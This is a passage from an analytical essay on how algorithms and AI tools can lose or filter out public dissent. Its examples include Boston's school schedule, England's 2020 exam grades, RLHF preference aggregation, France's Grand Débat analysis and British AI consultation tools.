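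The more serious objection is that whoever does the laundering may dismiss legitimate grievances. Harsanyi's list of preferences to exclude contains "resentment", which is also an ordinary word for what people feel when somebody wrongs them. An official in the 1960s could have dismissed the anger of Black Americans as resentment and believed she was being rigorous. Officials can avoid this mistake by filtering out wishes but not claims. If riders want to see a councillor humiliated for breaking a promise, the council can give that wish no weight and still find out whether he broke the promise.

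The same distinction applies to anger that does not deserve to be satisfied at all. The white supremacist in Lepoutre's example should have no say in where his black neighbours may live, but his rage is still good evidence that they may need protection.

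## How can an optimizing system discard protest?

A formal procedure can discard anger before anyone has read it, even if nobody involved dislikes protesters. By contrast, an official who refuses to give a racist's rage any weight has to read his letter first. A procedure can discard anger in four ways. It may have no place to record the anger. It may record the anger but lose it in an average. It may filter the anger out as noise or abuse. Or it may count complaints and protests against its score, so that the score improves when people go quiet for any reason.

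### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston's 125 public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, because each bus served several schools in turn. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that 73% of secondary students started at or before 8 a.m., which paediatricians consider too early for teenagers, and a third of elementary pupils finished after 4 p.m. Starting every school at 8:30 would have required far more buses. The district turned to researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had won its bus-routing competition. Their program searched for schedules that let teenagers start later and young children finish earlier, shared good start times more equally between racial groups, and kept bus costs down.

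By these measures the plan was a big improvement. The share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. would have risen from 27% to 94%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. would have fallen from 33% to 15%. Parents most preferred start times between 8 and 9. Under the old schedule, 39% of white students had one, and white students were the only group for whom this was the most common slot. Under the new schedule, about 54% of each major racial group would have had one, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019).

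The school committee approved the change on 6 December, and the district published each school's new hours. Start times would change at 84% of schools, and by two hours or more at 17 elementary schools. Some children would go from a 9:30 start to 7:15. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and parents came to a committee meeting with signs reading "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets". On 22 December the district dropped the plan. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) quotes the superintendent, Tommy Chang, who wrote that the shifts had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

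Chang's letter describes what the objective had missed. The program scored a schedule mainly by the hours it gave each school, with little weight on how much those hours differed from the ones families had built their lives around. Parents of a child who finishes at 1:55 have to find several hours of care or leave work. After-school care for two children at one Boston YMCA cost more than $700 a month, when a family of four at the poverty line had about $2,100 a month to live on.

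The district had surveyed thousands of parents and staff, held 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 people. But it asked which start times they preferred in general, and didn't effectively explain how the hours at their own schools might shift. Few parents could have used the survey to object to a two-hour change that nobody had yet described to them. The district first learned of these objections through parents' anger.

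Another reading is that better-off parents blocked a fairer schedule. Joi Ito, then director of MIT's Media Lab, had signed a newspaper article criticising the district. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito (2018) recounts that he changed his mind after the researchers showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, in a school system where about 15% of families are. Schools in whiter, richer areas had more of the prized start times, so families there stood to lose from the plan, while families who stood to gain probably paid less attention. WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback* reports that Chang still saw "institutional inequities" in the old schedule after he withdrew the new one.

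This reading explains who filled the room, but not why the Boston branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, sided with the protesters. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times*, the NAACP and two other groups welcomed later high school starts but opposed 7:15 starts for the youngest children, which they said would hurt families of colour most. The NAACP pointed out that parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours. The district's equity analysis had measured who would get a good start time, but not which parents could rearrange their working day.

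So the protest was good evidence that the disruption was severe, but poor evidence that the old schedule was fairer. The district could have responded to the disruption without accepting that the old schedule was fairer. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, proposed that no school should move by more than an hour from one year to the next, and the MIT team could have added a limit like that and run the program again. The resulting schedule would have been closer to the old one, so it would have kept more of the old inequality. Instead, the district dropped the new hours altogether and kept the new bus routes, which saved $3 million to $5 million a year.

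Some of the anger was about who had made the decision. The mayor appoints Boston's school committee, and a year later the city council held a hearing on whether voters should elect it instead. Jane Miller, who co-founded a parents' group to fight the new hours, said that many families felt "they are not being heard" (Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All*). Even a strict limit on schedule changes would not have addressed that complaint.

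Two of the Boston researchers later helped San Francisco change the hours of all 133 of its schools. This time they gave officials a spreadsheet tool for exploring thousands of good schedules instead of one best answer. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that the tool showed the disruption to routines alongside the costs, and that a majority of the elementary families and staff surveyed approved of the result. San Francisco also had an easier task. According to UVA Darden's *Optimization for School Schedules*, a state law required the change, and pupils were still learning online, so the old routines had already lapsed. Satisfaction varied between groups. *Surprise?* (2023), a summary of 6,304 survey responses, gives an average of 3.26 out of 5, with 3.41 among Asian families and 2.98 among African American families.

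### England's exam grades

When the government cancelled exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had to produce grades without them. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual expected the teachers' grades to be generous, so for larger classes it used only the ranking. A statistical model predicted each school's spread of grades, mostly from its results in the previous three years, and pupils received those grades in rank order. If nobody at a school had earned the top grade in chemistry in those three years, its best chemistry pupil was unlikely to get one, however good she was.

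On 13 August, nearly 40% of A-level grades, which decide university places, were lower than the grades teachers had submitted. Students protested outside the Department for Education. On 17 August the government dropped the model and let students keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

The model kept national results close to those of earlier years, as its designers had asked. Ofqual's chair told MPs that it had failed to win public confidence even where it was working exactly as intended. Candidates would not accept a lower grade based on rankings and predictions, and they had a grievance in the strict sense. A pupil with a B could complain that nobody had looked at her work, even if she would have got a B in the exam. She was owed a judgement about herself, which the model did not provide however accurate it was across the country.

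The protest also drew attention to an advantage for private schools. The model was unreliable for very small classes, which are more common in private schools, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' generous grades in those classes. Ofqual already knew of this problem and had failed to find a solution, but it kept the model because standardisation still reduced private schools' relative advantage overall. It seems to have misjudged whether pupils would put up with the procedure. It had consulted exam boards and education unions to secure their support, but pupils were the ones receiving the grades. It also had a late warning when the Scottish government abandoned a similar system after protests, two days before the English results came out.

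People other than the protesters also had a stake in the grades. With teachers' grades restored, the share of A-levels at the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two-fifths. Universities had to find room for students they had already turned away, and the next year's candidates had to compete against the inflated grades. Pupils with strict teachers gained least. Officials who learn from a protest that a procedure is unacceptable still have to ask who will be worse off under its replacement, because those people may not be protesting.

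### Simulated citizens who cannot refuse

Boston and Ofqual tested their objectives on real people, who could object, but two projects from 2022 first designed policies with simulated people.

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues simulated a small economy whose workers gathered materials, traded them and built houses for income. A separate program set income tax rates and scored higher when the economy was both productive and equal. The workers could work less when taxes rose, and some learned to shift income between periods to pay less tax. In Hirschman's terms, this is a kind of partial exit, but the workers had no voice because the simulation gave them no way to call a tax unjust or refuse to pay it. A tax that real people would riot over could therefore score well if the simulated workers kept working.

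*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, by Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, went further by including votes. Groups of four players started with unequal numbers of coins and chose how many to put into a shared fund, which grew. A rule then divided the fund among them. The researchers trained a program to find a rule that would win elections among simulated players, which imitated the choices and votes of earlier human participants. Real players then preferred this rule to standard ones such as equal shares.

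Letting players vote between two rules is a real advance on using a score that the designers pick themselves, but the players could not reject both rules. The winning rule paid almost nothing to people who contributed only a small part of their coins, which is a sensible way to discourage free riders. A player who held back her coins because she thought the starting shares were unjust would also have received almost nothing.

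### How pooled ratings lose intensity

Anger that does reach the data can still disappear when a program combines it with everyone else's opinions. The clearest mathematical account comes from research on chatbots. Developers train these partly by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A program gives every answer a score u that fits the choices as well as possible, assuming that

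P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The chatbot then learns to produce high-scoring answers. The formula assumes that all raters have the same preferences and sometimes make mistakes. If 20% of them prefer b, the program treats their choices as evidence that the two answers are fairly close in quality. It cannot represent a fifth of the population wanting something different.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ and nobody records who made which choice, the scores rank the answers by their Borda count, here meaning the average probability that an answer beats another one. This happens because the program adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted wins against all the others match its observed wins, so an answer that wins more often gets a higher score.

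Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students about college and is trained on ratings from mostly well-off people. Suppose 80% of the raters slightly dislike reading about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students, and each lose 1 unit of welfare when the chatbot mentions it. The other 20% gain 20 units each, because they need the grant to afford college. Including the information raises average welfare by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But raters prefer the answer that includes it in only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The same would happen if each low-income student gained 2,000 units. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can reliably recover average welfare from anonymous comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

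With more than two options, a Borda count can partly reflect how strongly people feel. In the earlier example with a bookable taxi, keeping the bus route beat closing it only because the riders ranked the taxi above closure. A program trained on the town's pooled answers would reach the same result, so what it learns depends on which alternatives the designers included. Raters could also change the result by misreporting their preferences, as voters can.

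Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they don't conclude that a system should always favour the people who care most. They propose estimating a range of scores for each answer, so that designers can at least see where people disagree. They tested this on a dataset that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, without telling the program which was which. The answers themselves accounted for 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when the program saw only one kind of rating. A designer who sees the lower figure knows that something is missing from the data, but not who disagrees or why.

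Researchers have since studied the problem as pluralistic alignment, which means building AI systems that reflect many people's values instead of one blended set. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that a developer who wants a single model to serve different types of user well on average needs some information about who gave which rating, and that even a little helps. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found a gap at an earlier stage, in the answers people are given to rate. In its survey of 15,000 people in five countries, people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models did. When the answers are similar, raters choosing between them can't show that they wanted something different.

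These improvements are better at recovering preferences than grievances. A rater can choose which of two replies about the bus she prefers, but she can't use that choice to report that the council broke a promise. Similarly, software that condenses thousands of written comments into a page may leave out the unusual ones.

### Filtering out the rude and the unusual

Public bodies have good reasons to filter what people send them, since staff shouldn't have to read threats or waste time on fake letters. But a filter for tone also sorts people by how badly a policy affects them.

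Suppose a council receives 100 letters about a plan to cut a bus route, 50 from riders and 50 from other people. Software sets aside the letters it rates as abusive, which are 40% of the riders' letters and 10% of the others. That leaves 30 letters from riders and 45 from other people, so the riders' share falls from 50% to 40%. The riders whose letters were set aside were probably the angriest, and someone who read only the remaining 75 couldn't tell that those letters were missing.

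Filters also misjudge some groups more often than others. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that software trained on standard datasets was up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when African Americans wrote them. Such software has improved a great deal since then, but the mistake began with human labellers who misjudged a dialect, and a more capable program can learn their misjudgement more exactly. These errors give another reason to keep quiet to people who already hide their anger because others treat it as a threat.

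Statistical cleaning can also discard protest, even when no one judges its tone. Analysts commonly drop extreme values because many are typing errors. If 9,000 riders save two minutes and 100 lose an hour, a rule that removes the most extreme 2% of journeys removes all 100 riders who were harmed.

### When complaints are the cost

A system can also record anger accurately, without filtering or averaging it, and still fail to help the people who are angry. Suppose a bus agency gets 1,000 complaints a month and its managers earn a better rating when the number falls. Repairing the buses would halve the complaints and cost $10,000, while adding a login and three more pages to the complaint form would halve them for $1,000.

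| Option | Cost | Complaints a month | Breakdowns a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Repair the buses | $10,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Make the form harder | $1,000 | 500 | 2,000 |

Suppose a bus agency receives 1,000 complaints a month and can halve them either by repairing its buses or by making the complaint form harder to complete, which costs a tenth as much. An optimizer told to halve complaints as cheaply as possible would choose the harder form. If each further change to the form also halved the remaining complaints, ten changes would cost as much as one repair and leave about one complaint a month, but the buses would break down as often as before. The agency also couldn't tell from the drop in complaints whether service had improved, because a fall from 1,000 to 500 is just as likely after a harder form as after a repair.

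Making a complaint form harder to complete can serve an honest purpose. It deters people with idle complaints, just as having to give up a Saturday deters people who care little about a protest. But it also deters riders who have no internet connection or speak little English, and the agency's score is the same whichever group gives up.

In this example, the managers can fix the problem by measuring breakdowns directly. If they count each breakdown as a cost of more than $9, preventing the extra 1,000 breakdowns is worth more than the extra $9,000 for repairs, and the optimizer repairs the buses. But this works only for harms that someone has thought to measure. If a rider complains that the agency signed a contract before asking her opinion, there is no breakdown to count, so the harder form removes her complaint without changing anything else in the table.

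### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Police in China have responded to unrest partly by buying technology that makes it riskier to take part. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 reported episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition software. Where unrest was one standard deviation higher in one quarter, purchases by police and other security agencies were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next. Purchases rose mainly after the unrest, not before it. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, when they looked only at unrest that weather could predict, which is evidence that the unrest caused the purchases.

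They then tested whether the software worked. Comparing places with more and less of it would mislead, because police buy it where unrest is common. So they measured how much unrest followed weather that favoured it. In places with one standard deviation more of the software, the effect of such weather was about a quarter smaller. The estimate is imprecise and is consistent with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Two other results make the finding more believable. Software that other branches of government bought, for uses such as hospitals and schools, made no difference, and police software combined with high-resolution cameras cut the weather's effect by at least half. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

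The drop in unrest is weak evidence about whether people's grievances had shrunk. An official who reads it as contentment makes the same mistake as the bus manager with the new form. The contracts may also have made suppression easier to buy. Firms that won them were producing about 49% more software products two years later, for both governments and commercial customers.

Yet some autocracies tolerate protest because they learn from it. In *Regularizing Rioting* (2013), the political scientist Peter Lorentzen argued that China's central government benefits from allowing small protests over matters such as unpaid wages or seized land. It learns which groups are discontented, so that it can buy them off, and which local officials are corrupt. In his model, some risk of punishment is useful because it deters people with minor grievances, which makes protest a better sign of serious discontent.

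The evidence on what Chinese censors allow is mixed. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found that censors left much criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might bring people together to act. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, found very large numbers of posts about protests and strikes on Sina Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, and argued that the government leaves them up partly to monitor local officials. Both studies used posts from before 2014, so censors may behave differently now.

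A government can tolerate protest and also buy surveillance cameras because different officials make the two decisions. The central government wants to know which mayors steal land, while the mayor wants a quiet city. Beraja and colleagues studied purchases by local agencies, which benefit from quiet however they get it. If the cameras work, they may also suppress news about the officials who bought them. This explanation is a conjecture, since the study measured unrest and not what Beijing knew about it.

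## What was lost when France turned a revolt into data?

In early 2019, after the Yellow Vest protests, the French government asked people to write down why they were protesting. People typed about five million answers into an official website and wrote more than 200,000 entries in notebooks at their town halls. A polling company turned the typed answers into percentages, while the notebooks went into archives, where hardly anyone could read them for six years.

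### The tax and the protesters

France introduced a carbon tax on fossil fuels in 2014 at €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide. It reached €44.60 in 2018, and the government planned to raise it to €86.20 by 2022. In 2019, 3,354 American economists signed a letter supporting a carbon tax whose revenue would be paid back to everyone in equal shares. The French government put most of the money from its tax into its general budget.

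In November 2018, after a petition against petrol prices, hundreds of thousands of people put on yellow safety vests, occupied roundabouts and marched in Paris on Saturdays. Many were also angry about a new 80 km/h speed limit, and their demands soon grew to include wages, the cost of living and fairer taxes. By the end of the year the government had frozen the fuel tax.

In *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, Douenne and Fabre (2020) surveyed 3,002 French adults in February and March 2019. They asked about a new carbon tax rather than the rise the government had just abandoned. The new tax, set at €50 per tonne, would add about 11 cents to a litre of petrol and pay every adult €110 a year. From official data on household spending, they estimated that 70% of households would come out ahead, but only 14% of respondents expected to. Adjusted for household size, the average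 household would gain €24 a year, while the average respondent expected to lose €89. Only 10% approved of the plan.

The researchers then told people whether a household like theirs would probably gain or lose, adding that such estimates were right five times out of six. Only 12% of those who had expected to lose believed the news that they would probably gain, while 82% of those who had expected to gain believed the news that they would probably lose. People who supported the Yellow Vests were especially likely to dismiss good news. Douenne and Fabre see this as motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits a position they already hold.

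Distrust could produce the same pattern. Someone who expects the government to collect the tax and never pay the dividend has good reason to dismiss good news and believe bad news. The size of the gap fits too. On the same adjusted scale, the dividend was worth roughly €130 a year, so the tax must have cost the average household about €110. Someone who expected the tax without the dividend would predict a loss of about €110, which isn't far from €89. This rough calculation doesn't prove that distrust was the cause. Douenne and Fabre say they can't separate the explanations with their data, and *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), the published version, lists distrust, uncertainty and motivated reasoning side by side.

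The beliefs mattered, because people who were convinced they would not lose money became about 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax as a result. But the survey doesn't show that the original protesters had misunderstood their situation. The tax they marched against paid no dividend, so drivers were right to expect it to cost them money. Some of the doubts about the new plan were reasonable too. Only 17% thought it would be effective against pollution and climate change, and the researchers' simulation implies that it would cut French emissions by about 0.8%.

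People could also oppose the tax without opposing climate policy. In a later summary, Douenne and Fabre report that the vast majority of respondents were concerned about climate change and supported other measures, especially public investment. Many had no alternative to driving. An official who recorded the revolt as opposition to protecting the environment would have been wrong about most of the country.

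### How five million answers became percentages

President Emmanuel Macron announced a "Great National Debate", which opened on 15 January 2019. The government chose four themes: the environment, taxes and public spending, democracy, and the organisation of the state. The debate included public meetings and an online questionnaire with 52 multiple-choice questions and 78 open-ended ones. About 400,000 people took part in each theme. A quarter of the answers to one question were longer than 178 words.

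The government hired the polling company OpinionWay, which passed the open answers to Qwam, a text-analysis firm. In *Pour un traitement ouvert des données collectées lors du « Grand débat »*, a written question to the prime minister, the deputy Stéphane Peu asked how citizens could check the result. The government replied that the analysis relied on human intelligence assisted by computers, not artificial intelligence. Qwam's program found associations between words, and teams of people used these to pick out the most common proposals. But the firms' own methodological note described artificial intelligence techniques, including deep learning, followed by human checks.

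For each open question, the official report listed categories of answers with percentages. One question asked how to represent different political views better. Of 118,356 contributions, 42.0% called for proportional representation, 8.0% for changes to voting rules and 3.7% for reform of parliament. Only 0.7% called for referendums that citizens could trigger, a central Yellow Vest demand, though people may have raised it under other questions. Another 31.5% were blank, and the report classed 20.0% as "too rarely cited or unclassifiable".

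That last group contained about 23,700 answers, from 29% of the people who had written anything. The smallest category on the list held 0.4% of contributions, or about 470 people. So if 300 people had described the same problem in detail, their answers would probably have ended up in the leftover group. Other questions left roughly 15% to 30% of contributions unclassified.

### Counting the answers again

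Bellet, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Pour plus de transparence dans l'analyse automatique des consultations ouvertes*, could not reproduce these percentages. The firms had not published their code, explained how they chose the categories or disclosed which answers went into which category. The researchers therefore took the official category names as given and sorted the answers themselves. They turned each answer and each category name into a list of numbers representing its wording, and put an answer into a category if the two lists were similar enough. They used four standard ways of representing text, from simple word counts to a neural network.

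One question asked people whom they trusted most to represent them in society, and why. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the similarity threshold so that 13.2% of answers stayed unclassified, the same share as in the official report.

| Category | Official report | Four automatic methods |
|---|---|---|
| Local elected officials | 27.4% | 31–39% |
| Lack of trust | 23.2% | 34–50% |
| How votes and elections work | 3.8% | 22–31% |

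The four methods gave different results from each other and from the official report, and they tended to put answers in too many categories. Most of them ignored word order, so they could not distinguish "I trust" from "I don't trust". They may have matched any answer that repeated the word "trust" from the question to "lack of trust". The table is therefore poor evidence of how many people distrusted everyone, though it is good evidence that the percentages depend heavily on the method.

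The researchers' hand counts are more convincing. One question on the environment asked who should be responsible for offering people alternative solutions. The official report put "public actors" at 43.4%. When the researchers sorted the answers by hand, they got 54.5%, a difference of around 15,000 answers. They also found about 7,000 people (4.5%) who said individuals should find solutions for themselves, in phrases such as "I'm a grown-up" and "it's my problem". The official report had no category for this, although it listed smaller ones. The researchers' own software missed 72% of the answers they had assigned to public actors by hand.

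Bellet and colleagues object that the report presented one possible reading as the result, though they don't question the seriousness or impartiality of OpinionWay and Qwam. They suspect that the unclassified answers included angry outbursts and original ideas, and suggest that a second analysis could have looked for both. Nobody has measured how many of those answers were angry. The people who wrote to the government also could not find out which category their answers had gone into.

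### What the questions left out

The Yellow Vests distrusted the official website and set up their own, called the "Vrai Débat", or "real debate". *Que peuvent les algorithmes de plongement de mots pour l'analyse sociologique* (Suignard, Escoffier and colleagues, 2021) compared what people wrote about the environment on the two sites. People on the official site wrote more about climate change, economic growth and the need for citizens to change their habits, while those on the Yellow Vests' site wrote more about speed cameras, food, cruelty in slaughterhouses, household bills and privatisation.

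The questionnaire caused some of this difference. The longer version of the study, *Un discours et un public "Gilets Jaunes" au coeur du Grand Débat* (2022), points out that a multiple-choice question on the official site had already offered climate disruption, coastal erosion and air pollution as possible concerns. It isn't surprising that people then wrote about them.

The people at the official public meetings also differed from the Yellow Vests. Their average age was 57, half of those surveyed were retired and 62% had a higher-education qualification. In a separate survey of Yellow Vest groups on Facebook, about two-thirds of the members were in a precarious situation, twice the national rate. Less is known about the people who used the official website. Suignard and colleagues estimated that 36% of them supported the Yellow Vests, using software trained on another site whose users had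 stated their position. The software made many mistakes (it scored about 0.64 out of 1), and that site's users were much younger. But another researcher got about 40% by a different method, so many of the official answers probably came from people who sympathised with the revolt.

### The notebooks in the town halls

People had started writing down their grievances before the government asked for them. Yellow Vests collected lists on the roundabouts in November 2018, and from 8 December an association of rural mayors encouraged town halls to put out notebooks. Many people called them *cahiers de doléances*, or grievance notebooks, after the lists that French communities drew up before the revolution of 1789. The government then adopted the idea for its debate and called the notebooks "citizens' notebooks".

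Baciocchi, Benoit-Lévy and colleagues (2024), in *Déchiffrer les cahiers de doléances*, read all 978 grievances in 162 notebooks from the Somme, in northern France. Based on the third that had exact dates, they estimate that people wrote more than 40% of the grievances before the official debate began. In the town of Abbeville, officials started a new notebook on 15 January, although the one titled "grievance notebook of the Yellow Vests" still had empty pages. In another town, officials wrote "Great National Debate" above the original title and added "and proposals" after "grievances". A reader who knows only the official dates would think people wrote these notebooks in response to the president's invitation, but many of the entries were part of the protest that had forced him to make it.

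The notebooks also show how people responded to each other. In Amiens, the largest city in the Somme, they wrote "+1" beside entries they agreed with. In the small town of Flixecourt, three people in a row demanded the return of the wealth tax, a review of pensions and an end to sales tax on essential goods. A transcript that treats every entry as a separate opinion loses these exchanges. According to Baciocchi and colleagues, the contractors who digitised the notebooks never properly defined what counted as one grievance, made transcription errors and got the total wrong. The contractors worked from 19,899 scanned notebooks, but the researchers estimate, based on the Somme, that there were more than 25,000.

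In Gironde, in the south-west, a group of Yellow Vests, other citizens and academics transcribed 1,996 grievances. Della Sudda (2022) reports that they used software to group the words into ten themes. The largest, with 15.4% of the text, was "the power to live", which covers being able to afford housing, heating, food and care. None of the government's four themes was about this. Much of the anger targeted Macron personally. One writer wanted him to come down from his pedestal and speak to the people without arrogance, a complaint about disrespect that doesn't fit a list of policy proposals.

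The notebooks are also an incomplete record of the revolt. Only 35 of the Gironde writers signed as Yellow Vests. Of the 160 people who gave an occupation, 120 were retired. In the Somme, half of the notebooks contained fewer than two grievances, probably in part because people had to visit the town hall during working hours. Some people used the notebooks to ask for local repairs, and campaign groups inserted printed texts. The anthropologist Alix Levain also warns that the notebooks are hard to interpret because researchers know little about the circumstances in which people wrote them. But Calvo Valenzuela explains in *Looking Back at Alix Levain's Lecture* that Levain's team found evidence of a popular kind of environmentalism. People demanded protection for the coast and farmland while attacking the rules on diesel that had helped set off the protests.

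### Six years in the archives

France's national library scanned the notebooks, a contractor transcribed them, and the consulting firm Roland Berger analysed them with two partners. The government gave a good reason for not putting them online in 2019. People had described their incomes, illnesses and family troubles without agreeing to publication. The government said it was looking into anonymising the notebooks. In the meantime, people could read them in the archives only if they could justify their interest.

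Macron was due to present his conclusions on the evening in April 2019 when Notre-Dame caught fire. He announced income tax cuts and other measures ten days later, so the claim in Fourel's *Les cahiers de doléances* (2026) that the exercise was abandoned after the fire is too strong. But Fourel also quotes Gilles Proriol, whose company had analysed the contributions, as saying that nobody at the president's office ever met him to discuss the work. Proriol said that in the end it had supplied talking points.

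Fourel, a critic of the government, believes the notebooks show the country's real priorities. He reports that the wealth tax was the most common proposal and that, by Proriol's count, immigration, security and terrorism made up only 3% to 4% of grievances. This is useful evidence about the people who wrote in the notebooks, but most French people didn't, so it can't settle what the whole country cared about. The official questionnaire gives his view a little support, since its question on how to respond to migration drew a very large number of empty answers.

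On 11 March 2025 the National Assembly voted unanimously to make the notebooks public. The government opened the archives on 29 April, so anyone can now ask to read the originals. A working group began planning how to put them online, but the government fell in September and its caretaker ministers cancelled the next meeting. In *Annulation de la publication des cahiers d'expression libre*, the left-wing deputy Arnaud Le Gall objected that the Assembly had voted for publication long before the government fell. The meetings resumed in October.

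The government's public transformation office (DITP) announced on 2 April 2026, in *Mise en ligne des cahiers de doléances du Grand Débat national*, that the notebooks would be online by 2027. Campus Condorcet, a public research centre near Paris, will use AI to transcribe the scans and remove personal details, first on a sample and then on the whole collection. AI may well make fewer transcription errors than the contractors did in 2019. Removing personal details without losing content is harder, because a widow's pension or a man's illness may be both private and the whole point of the complaint.

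### Software, questions or politics?

The software's mistakes were the easiest to repair because the government published the typed answers. Bellet and colleagues could recount some of them, and anyone can still read the ones in the leftover group. The damage came from treating the percentages as the answers. Someone who read only the official report would have underestimated by about a fifth how common at least one view was, and missed others completely.

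The choice of questions did more lasting harm, because nobody can go back and count answers that people never gave. It also made the answers people did give harder for the software to classify. People could write about heating bills or an arrogant president in any of the 78 boxes, but answers that ignored the question tended to end up as "unclassifiable". The Yellow Vests' website and the early notebooks preserve some of what those people would have said, but from far fewer of them.

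The strongest evidence of political neglect is how long the notebooks stayed closed. Privacy was an obstacle to putting them online, but the 2025 order opened the originals to readers without any new technology, and a government could have issued it years earlier. The evidence on what officials learned in 2019 is weaker, since it comes mostly from Proriol. Officials knew at least some of what the notebooks said, because the government had asked its regional prefects to summarise the first ones. By 10 January, when the tax was already frozen, a newspaper was reporting from that summary that the writers were especially angry at elites and at the speed limit.

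So the main demands reached the government before Qwam had analysed any answers, because the protesters had made them impossible to miss. The notebooks could have added detail about particular lives and places, and given officials a chance to reply to the people who had written. Better software, including the large language models that governments now use to summarise comments, could have found more of that detail, but it couldn't have made officials reply. According to Fourel, many of the writers left a phone number or an address, so officials could have called a few hundred of them in the spring of 2019 without any software.

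## Do AI tools that read or imitate the public keep dissent?

In 2019 the French government needed a text-analysis firm and teams of people to sort the answers to its debate. Governments now give much of this work to large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025, *Consult Evaluation*). At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments on their rules, according to *DOCKET*. The software reads every response, while officials working by hand sometimes analyse only a sample.

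### A thousand comments about a bus

Suppose the council invites comments on closing the old bus route and receives 1,000. Four hundred are copies of one form letter. Twenty consist of a few words, such as "Shame on you". Another 150 people complain about the walk to the new stop, which 30 of them can't manage. Three people point out that the council promised ten more years of service.

Some information disappears while the council collects the comments. If its form asks how to improve the new route, people who don't want a new route have to put their objection in the wrong box, as many French writers did. Staff may also have to remove personal details first, which can remove what the complaint was about. The French notebooks face the same risk. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from the ministry responsible for planning in England, reports that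 removing these details and formatting the text took some planning authorities two to three weeks, along with repeated runs of the tool.

The software then groups near-identical comments, which turns the 400 form letters into one. Unless someone records the number, the council no longer knows how many people signed the letter. Cleaning rules can also remove very short comments. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, looked for lost dissent in a Canadian consultation, but first deleted answers of fewer than five words on the grounds that they made no real point, a rule that would remove "Shame on you."

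Next, a language model reads the remaining comments in batches, lists the themes and merges similar ones. The walk to the new stop will certainly become a theme, but the model may leave out the broken promise or merge it into something like "communication". The model then rereads the comments and marks which themes each one contains. Each mark is a yes or a no, so the 30 people who can't reach the stop get the same mark as the 120 who find the walk annoying.

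Finally, the software counts the marks, and a person or a model writes the summary: "Respondents raised concerns about access to the new stop." This is accurate, but a councillor who reads only the summary won't learn that 30 people would be stranded, that 400 signed a letter or that the council broke a promise.

### What the British tests covered

Consult, a tool built by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), follows most of these steps. According to *Consult*, DSIT's public record of how the tool works, a language model labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then lists topics, merges similar ones and rewords any that imply approval or disapproval. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the finished list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

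The rewording is useful because a topic called "bus service" can include people on both sides, rather than only the opponents who would fit under "reckless bus cuts". A separate label still records which side each person took, but neither the topic nor the label records how much the person cares. Someone who calls the closure a slight nuisance and someone who says it will end her treatment could both be recorded as "disagree" plus "access to the new stop".

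DSIT tested Consult on real responses. Two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior colleague decided on the correct answers. On whether a response was for or against the proposal, Consult matched the senior colleague's answers about 85% of the time, which was comparable to the advisers. On themes, Consult matched them 62% of the time and the advisers 70–73%. The advisers agreed with each other on themes only 62% of the time, and they made procedural errors, such as skipping a response, in about 2.5% of cases. So officials can't assume that people would have done much better than the software.

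Makinson and colleagues then tested Consult on a live Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials checked and corrected the themes the software assigned to each response. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses. The average F1 score was 0.76. F1 is 1 when the software assigns exactly the right themes, and it falls when the software misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If an official finds two themes and the software finds only one of them, the score for that response is 0.67.

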